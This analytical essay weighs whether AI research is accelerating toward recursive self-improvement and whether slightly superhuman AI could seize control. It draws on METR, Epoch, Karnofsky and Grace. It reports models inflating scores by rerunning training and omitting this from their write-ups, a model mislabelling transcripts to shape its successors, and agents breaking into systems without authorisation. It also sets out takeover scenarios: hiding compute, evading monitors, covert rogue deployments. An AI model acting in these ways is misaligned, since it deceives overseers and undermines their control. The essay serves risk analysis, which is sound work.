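Another reader, dprkay (2026), had Claude redraw METR's graph in several ways. *dprkay's Shortform* reports that the scores also fit a single jump, when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate. This is a modest revision, and the faster progress after the jump would still need an explanation.

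Doubling the rate of progress requires a much larger increase in labour. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out that training compute also contributes to progress and hasn't accelerated, so to double overall progress, research methods must improve perhaps two to three times as fast as before. If labour and experiments matter equally, labour has to grow by the square of that, or four to nine times. New ideas also get harder to find, and she guesses that the required increase in labour is now around tenfold, close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff informally report. Under Kwa's formula, a 3.5-fold gain is enough, mainly because the formula doesn't separate out training compute.

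Cotra had not seen the redacted evidence. She thinks a simple extrapolation, in which each improvement in AI speeds up the next, leads to superintelligence within a year. The Anthropic policy she discusses defines "dramatic acceleration" as progress at twice the fastest earlier rate, plausibly because of AI. In her reading, the company has already reached that point, though Anthropic had said only that it "may imminently" do so. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

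Staff estimates of their own productivity may be unreliable. Kwa recalls a 2025 METR experiment in which programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. In a METR survey this spring (METR, 2026), people reported a median threefold increase in speed from AI but only a 1.4- to 2-fold increase in the value of their work.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) avoids some of these problems by randomly assigning participants to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. They had eight hours to make a training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This is evidence that newer models help more with one favourable kind of research, in which the result of each attempt is easy to measure. Nobody worked without AI, so the study doesn't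 measure how much either model helped compared with having no AI.

### Google, Epoch and Kaplan

Google DeepMind reported in October that it had seen no significant speed-up in its own progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt. A person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, and the company's internal measure of capability had risen steadily. One new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company put down to computing power and organisational investment.

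Koray Kavukcuoglu, the lab's chief, then called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities. But The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) explains the term as AI helping scientists to design, train and debug its successors. AI could be a major factor in that sense even if progress stayed steady, provided its help only offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. DeepMind's pace may also have changed between the two statements, since it released several models that autumn. Kavukcuoglu's remark is also weaker evidence than a measurement, because it came from an interview about why releases have become more frequent.

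*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's test of whether models could do a research project alone. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each got 3,000 GPU-hours (the equivalent of one GPU running for 3,000 hours) to invent a new post-training method. The standard for comparison was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. That technique came from a recent paper by human researchers, which neither model had seen, and neither had internet access.

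Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Fable 5's method failed to improve performance. On a more generous reading, Sol achieved 35%, but Sol's method made training much slower. Newer models that seemed to remember the paper did better but still didn't match its results, so the difficulty was in carrying out an idea as well as finding one. The test covers only one invention. Owen and Bye expect that models from a year earlier would have done far worse.

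Sol and Fable 5 also misled the people who read their results. Both repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a good score, and their written reasoning shows that they expected this to inflate the score. Fable 5 described the repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up barely mentioned them, and Sol's didn't mention them at all. If researchers have to check everything, they lose some of the time AI saves them.

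Epoch's results are compatible with METR's. A model that can't finish a project alone may still save a scientist most of the work of writing code and running experiments. METR's estimate also includes unreleased models, which Epoch could not test. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the acceleration is clear only when the graph includes those models.

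Much of the remaining difference comes from measuring at different stages of research. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though the company says this almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity. Kwa assumes that coding was half of a researcher's job and that the other half got no faster. On those assumptions, producing eight times as much code makes a researcher 2.8 times as productive. Research as a whole speeds up by only about 1.8 times, because the supply of chips didn't grow along with productivity. If AI also writes wordier code, as he suspects, both figures are lower. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) also distinguishes between agent use, lines of code and model scores. Someone who quotes figures for agent use as if they were model scores can make almost any company look close to an intelligence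 explosion.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that better algorithms have contributed most of the recent growth in capability. Most of the Claude models of 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, less than outsiders had usually estimated. This makes a software explosion more plausible, since a company can gain a lot of capability without enormous training runs. But Kaplan also called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Finding a better algorithm takes many experiments, even if using it afterwards takes little computing power, so the supply of chips may still limit progress at the research stage.

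Because of METR's findings, Davidson now expects AI to take over all AI research much sooner than he did before, but he is only moderately more confident that progress will then keep accelerating with a fixed supply of chips (*Updates from METR report*, Davidson, 2026). A doubling of speed from extra labour rules out the strictest view, that a shortage of chips would already have cancelled the benefit, but a shortage could still limit progress at a higher speed. METR saw no clear bottleneck ahead, though Anthropic redacted that analysis too.

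Nobody has shown that r is above the threshold, and a one-off doubling of speed is possible even if r is well below it. Even without an explosion, Davidson expects full automation to make progress two to three times faster, and doesn't think people are ready for that.

### A system working for itself

In all these cases, people run the process, choosing most of the projects, paying for the chips and deciding which model to train next. Kaplan writes that companies must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that they agree to stop at certain levels of capability until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Such a limit would restrain companies but wouldn't by itself stop a system from improving itself in secret.

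Such a system would need a reason to improve itself. A coding agent that wants to finish its task by Friday gains nothing from a successor that will be ready in March, so the goal would have to last, as premise 3 claims. The successor would also have to share that goal. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people can't yet choose what a powerful AI will want, and a moderately capable system may be no better at this than people are. If it trained a much stronger successor with current methods, it could easily lose control to something with different aims. It might avoid this by making small changes to itself and testing each one, but that would be slower.

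It would also need chips. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 operations per second, a training run of 10^26 operations occupies about 29,000 of them for 100 days. A company would very probably notice that. Post-training takes far less. The 3,000 GPU-hours in Epoch's test amount to 125 chips for a day, which a careless company might miss. But Sol and Fable 5 achieved almost nothing with that much computing power. For now, the projects a system could most easily hide are too small to make it much stronger, although this could change quickly if models got better at research.

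Secrecy would also be difficult because the system would have to do the parts of research that people still do for it, over weeks or months, while its operators watched its activity and possibly replaced it with a newer model. It might well gain access to research computers, since OpenAI has reported that agents ran commands on its own without permission in July. Those agents were looking for private grading code and didn't try to train anything.

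A system could influence its successors more easily by biasing work that people have already asked it to do, which requires no stolen chips or hidden research programme. Claude Mythos Preview did something like this on a small scale when it mislabelled transcripts that it believed would train future models to be more obedient. Such bias wouldn't make the next model more capable, but it could pass on a goal to a model that the company was making more capable anyway. People would have to find the bias by checking the work, and models have already misled people about their results in ordinary research such as Epoch's.

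AI research under human direction doesn't require general, open-ended planning. A system has to plan experiments, but the limited planning that premise 1 most plausibly requires is enough for that, and people can do the rest. Some of the work needs even less planning. A program can try thousands of small changes to a training script and keep whichever run fastest, much as evolution improved brains without foresight. By contrast, a system that improved itself for its own ends would have to evade the control of the people in charge and use its new abilities later, and it's hard to see how it could do that without planning across many subjects.

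The first process can still affect the second. A company may use obedient, modestly capable systems to build a much stronger one within a year or two, and the stronger system might have lasting goals even if none of its predecessors did. Faster research would also shorten the period in which Ngo hoped to hand alignment work to AI, unless alignment research speeds up as much as the rest.

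## Whether slightly superhuman planning is enough to seize control

Suppose a system plans well, has lasting goals of its own, isn't held back by its training, and is somewhat better than the best people at most intellectual work. The direct route in premise 5 is for it to seize control with the abilities it already has, though it might try to build a stronger successor first.

Until it has won, it runs on computers that somebody else owns and can switch off.

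### How much ability is sufficient

Yudkowsky's best-known argument is about a system whose cognitive powers are "sufficiently high". He thinks such a system would have little trouble becoming overwhelmingly powerful and independent of human infrastructure if it had a reasonable channel to the outside world. His usual example is self-replicating molecular machines, which he regards as a lower bound on what such a system could invent.

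The claim that a sufficiently powerful AI could take over is hard to dispute, because if a system failed, we could always conclude that it wasn't powerful enough. The open question is how much ability is enough. Yudkowsky points out that AlphaZero surpassed all human knowledge of Go after about a day of playing against itself. This is a good reason to expect that AI won't stop at human level, but it doesn't show that a system could take over while it is still near that level. AlphaZero could also practise on a huge number of complete games, and no system can rehearse a takeover that way.

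He does describe some abilities he would consider dangerous in an AI, such as building advanced nanomachines, using hacked computers to train something smarter than itself, and understanding people well enough to operate them like machinery. AI agents have already broken into real computer systems, but nobody has shown that they can do the rest.

Yudkowsky's doubts about pivotal acts are also a reason to doubt an early takeover. He thinks a weak system couldn't carry out a pivotal act, partly because the people who would resist are about as capable as the system. A takeover would have to overcome the same people and also stop them from building a rival AI. If he is right, a system too weak to do anything decisive on people's behalf would presumably struggle to take over.

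The comparison isn't exact, since a hostile system can use methods that nobody trying to save the world would accept. Wrecking things is also easier than controlling them, but a system that wrecked the electricity supply would soon lose the computers it runs on. Yudkowsky's argument therefore covers moderately capable AI only if the threshold is low, and he gives no strong reason to think it is.

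### The argument from numbers

Holden Karnofsky argues that AI systems could defeat humanity without being extraordinarily intelligent. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes, he imagines AI that can do roughly anything a person could do while working remotely from a computer. He assumes, for the sake of argument, that these systems cooperate to overthrow humanity. He thinks they could win by numbers, because training such a system takes far more computing power than running it, so the computers used to train one could then run many copies.

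He assumes that training takes 10^30 operations and that each copy needs 10^14 operations per second. The computers that trained the system could therefore run it for

10^30 / 10^14 = 10^16 seconds,

or about 317 million years. That is enough to run some 300 million copies for a year each, equal to about 6% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to rent more computers, and look for ways to run more copies on each one.

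Karnofsky took his figures from a forecasting report by Cotra and chose them to fit a system that arrives around 2036. Current figures give far fewer copies. Most of the Claude models of 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, according to Kaplan. Companies don't publish how much computation each copy needs, but a network performs roughly two operations per token for every weight it uses. If a model uses 100 billion weights per token and produces 50 tokens a second, it needs 10^13 operations per second.

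| Assumptions | Operations to train | Operations per second per copy | Copies for one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky's | 10^30 | 10^14 | 317 million |
| 2026 training, Karnofsky's running cost | 10^26 | 10^14 | 32,000 |
| 2026 training, illustrative running cost | 10^26 | 10^13 | 317,000 |

The bottom two rows are upper limits for most of these models, and they don't account for chips usually working less efficiently when they generate text. They also show that, oddly, under this argument, the less computing power a system takes to train, the fewer copies its training computers can run.

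If the training took 100 days, the same chips could run about 1.2 million copies at once, using the lower figure for compute per copy. This is in line with Amodei's estimate in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He expects that by about 2027 the resources used to train a powerful model will be able to run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. A million copies at ten times human speed could do the work of 10 million people, except when they had to wait for laboratories, slow software or someone's reply.

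An organisation of 1.2 million copies would be very large, but still far smaller than humanity. If computing power grows threefold a year, as Kwa estimates, and each copy needs the same amount to run, the number of copies would reach 120 million in a little over four years. By then, though, the systems would probably be more than moderately capable.

Most of the copies would also have jobs, and their owners would notice if the work stopped. If the copies could secretly spend 1% of their time on their own aims, 1.2 million of them would equal 12,000 full-time conspirators. One critic of Karnofsky's argument doubts that people would know how to manage hundreds of millions of such strange new workers, or that the workers would be useful outside certain sectors. That could slow the spread of AI, but the critic still finds a takeover plausible and doesn't think it depends on having that many AIs.

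Karnofsky accepts that switching off the computers would make a takeover harder, and that the copies would need somewhere to run that was safe from shutdown. He expects them to find it, either with the help of human allies or by hiding on a company's own computers while they appear to do their work. Even if people ran very few copies, he thinks an escaped copy could multiply, because anyone with enough money can rent computing power.

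He compares the situation to a huge and growing population of skilled people on another planet trying to bring down civilisation over the internet. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks AI is harmless because it has no body. But unlike people with their own planet, the AI copies would run in buildings where somebody else can cut off the power.

### A genius in the Stone Age

Grace doubts that individual intelligence is what makes people powerful. She imagines Alice, a Stone Age genius who may struggle all day to get a pot of water, and Bob, an average American who can buy drinks from overseas. Bob has more power because he inherits what other people have discovered and lives in a society that coordinates far better than Alice's. Grace therefore wouldn't expect a machine only somewhat smarter than a person to match what a whole society can do. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand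 people several years, even with the help of the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann.

She concedes that AI can learn much of what society knows by reading the internet, and that it will probably coordinate better than people. She also makes an exception for fields that depend on a few exceptional people, where a system that passes the best person passes everyone. Proving the Riemann hypothesis looks like such a case. Mathematicians all over the world had failed to prove it before Alpöge did so with Claude in November 2026. Weapons and factories depend on many more people, so a system can't surpass an arms industry just by being cleverer than its best engineer.

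Grace expects moderately capable AI to sell its work through the ordinary economy, with the money going to its owners. The AI may have no property, legal rights or position of authority, and people may choose not to give it any. A hostile system could steal money or persuade people to act for it, but it would then face the risks of committing crimes before it had any power to protect itself.

Grace also gives evidence that intelligence is not an overwhelming advantage. Elephants are smarter than gnats but don't rule them, and people with an IQ of 130 earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than average. The income comparison would tell us little if people were all very similar in ability, but Grace argues that human ability can vary widely. In chess, the gap between the best and worst human players is about 2,000 Elo points. The gap between amateur play and random moves may be of a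 similar size, though the estimates she found for it range from 400 to 2,800.

This is good evidence against a takeover by one slightly superhuman system. It is much weaker evidence against one by a million copies, because clever people don't share a goal and can't duplicate themselves. Grace's comparison with corporations fits that case better. Corporations pursue goals, seek power and do things that no individual could, and people still keep them more or less under control. But a corporation consists of people who can refuse an order, resign or go to the police. A company staffed entirely by copies of one hostile system would not have that safeguard.

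### Defenders with AI of their own

People defending themselves against a hostile AI would also have AI. Grace points out that an AI artist would be far faster than a human artist of 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than one in late 2022 who could use an image generator. Likewise, if people can get forecasts and technical advice from AI tools that have no goals of their own, a hostile agent with the same abilities may have only a small advantage over them.

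Agents have some advantages over a person with a tool. It may be impossible to train certain abilities without producing an agent. An agent can also keep its final goal in mind at every step, and it uses its own skills more smoothly than a person uses a separate program. Grace thinks this smoothness matters mostly for brief, fast tasks. People can easily stop to use a calculator for a large financial decision, but they won't do so for every item in a supermarket. She therefore expects people with tools to keep up with agents in advanced science, but agents to do better when a strategic situation changes rapidly.

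That exception is a problem for her argument, because a takeover attempt could involve many rapidly changing strategic situations. Since she wrote, companies have also turned their best AI into agents, so defenders who want the best tools will probably use agents too. Whether this helps the defenders depends on whether those agents side with them.

Karnofsky argues that a balance of power between companies or governments won't protect anyone if all their AI systems are willing to cooperate against people. This is true, but the hardest part is getting all the systems to be willing, and he assumes that. Copies of one model may share a goal because they have the same weights, but rival developers' models have different weights, and one of them might do better by exposing the plot than by joining it. Still, developers train on similar text with similar methods, so their models could make some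 of the same mistakes.

Defenders also have to use the protections they have. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company reported that monitors reading the models' written reasoning would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. According to MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026), those monitors were not running during the evaluations.

### Keeping a secret

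Large human conspiracies tend to fail because somebody talks. If each member has an independent 0.1% chance of revealing the plan, a thousand people keep the secret 37% of the time, and ten thousand keep it less than 0.01% of the time. Copies of a model are not independent in this way, so whatever keeps one copy quiet will probably keep the others quiet too. But if investigators find a way to make one copy confess, the same method will probably work on the rest, and investigators can question as many copies as they like.

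The July incident is evidence that copies can coordinate. About 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents joined the attack. But as MINT Research notes, they were gathering information about a check on the grader that OpenAI never ran. Their cooperation was impressive but based on a mistake, and mistakes like that would be a serious weakness in a takeover.

The copies would also have to avoid attention for a long time. Suppose a plan takes 200 steps that monitors could notice. If each step has a 2% chance of being caught, the plan has less than a 2% chance of finishing unnoticed, compared with 82% if each step has a 0.1% chance of being caught. Better monitoring can therefore make a large difference even when each check is unlikely to succeed.

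Karnofsky thinks there would probably be warning signs before an AI takeover, but he doubts that people could always act on them in time. Many people expect that one failed attempt would alert everybody, but he compares a takeover to a revolution, in which people may quickly start fighting once they see a chance of success.

Companies can also miss warning signs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. The models were told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but this was false because of a misconfiguration. One case happened in January, but Anthropic discovered it only in August, after an earlier search had missed it. The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe. The models had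 little reason to hide their actions, so a system that was trying to hide might have been harder to find.

When companies did notice the incidents, they reacted. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it would slow model development while it overhauled its research and training systems (X-Risk Daily, *X-Risk Weekly*, 2026). Anthropic also slowed some of its training, according to Cotra's *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). In September, METR's president testified about the incidents at a US Senate subcommittee hearing on rogue AI (Painter, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, 2026).

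Given these reactions, people would be unlikely to ignore an obvious takeover attempt. But a warning has limits, since companies slowed down but kept building stronger systems. A failed early attempt protects people only if they fix what caused the attempt before a more capable system tries again.

### What METR concluded about current systems

METR has examined whether AI agents inside companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that run without human knowledge or permission. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models in early 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concludes that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make them highly robust against security measures and monitoring. METR expected the robustness of such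 deployments to increase substantially within months.

The finding is close to a direct test of premise 5, because a deployment that people can easily find and stop is not a takeover. It also makes the first step hard to dismiss as implausible. METR admits that the companies could have withdrawn silently and could redact private information, so the public report may leave out some inconvenient details.

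Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues, among other things, that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and very unlikely to have severe misalignment that is both pervasive and unknown. It acknowledges that covert capabilities might be stronger than the company believes, that dangerous abilities or tendencies might change suddenly with scale, and that models might recognise tests more often than the company thinks.

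METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed that case in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed, as their best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm from the models' misalignment was low as of July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

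The reviewers called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples withheld from the public version, they also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their review was fairly light and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but redacted nothing.

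If the risk is low mainly because the models are weak, we can be reassured only while they remain weak. Their weakness is also hard to measure. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR still thought the model was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. The model sometimes misread subtle instructions, and on a more open-ended task it chose poor measures of success.

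Cotra adds that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control or seize it. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has just taught the models to do well on those benchmarks. Much of the case that AI systems won't seize control therefore depends on their limited ability, when ideally it would depend on evidence about their motives.

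### What would change the answer

For the systems of 2026, the answer is probably no. Grace describes two extremes that are useful here. If all the AI systems together were only slightly more capable than von Neumann, they probably couldn't take over the world, but if they were as capable as a million modern civilisations, they probably could. A million slightly superhuman copies would fall somewhere in between, and several things could move them towards success:

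- Agents could become reliable over weeks or months while people actively opposed them. Research projects are an easier test, because nobody is trying to make them fail.
- Rogue deployments could become hard to find or shut down. METR tentatively planned another assessment for late 2026, which could show how quickly this is changing.
- Cheaper operation or more chips could allow many more copies, and weak supervision could let them spend more of their time on their own aims.
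- Models from several developers could turn out to share a goal that conflicts with human control, so that defenders could no longer trust their own AI.
- People could give AI systems authority over money, factories, robots or weapons, leaving much less for the systems to seize.

Slightly superhuman planning is less likely to be enough to seize control if people have better monitoring, secure computers and defensive AI they have good reason to trust. Much also depends on how much authority people keep for themselves. Karnofsky expects them to use AI throughout the economy because it will be profitable, and they could do much of this even if AI stopped improving tomorrow.
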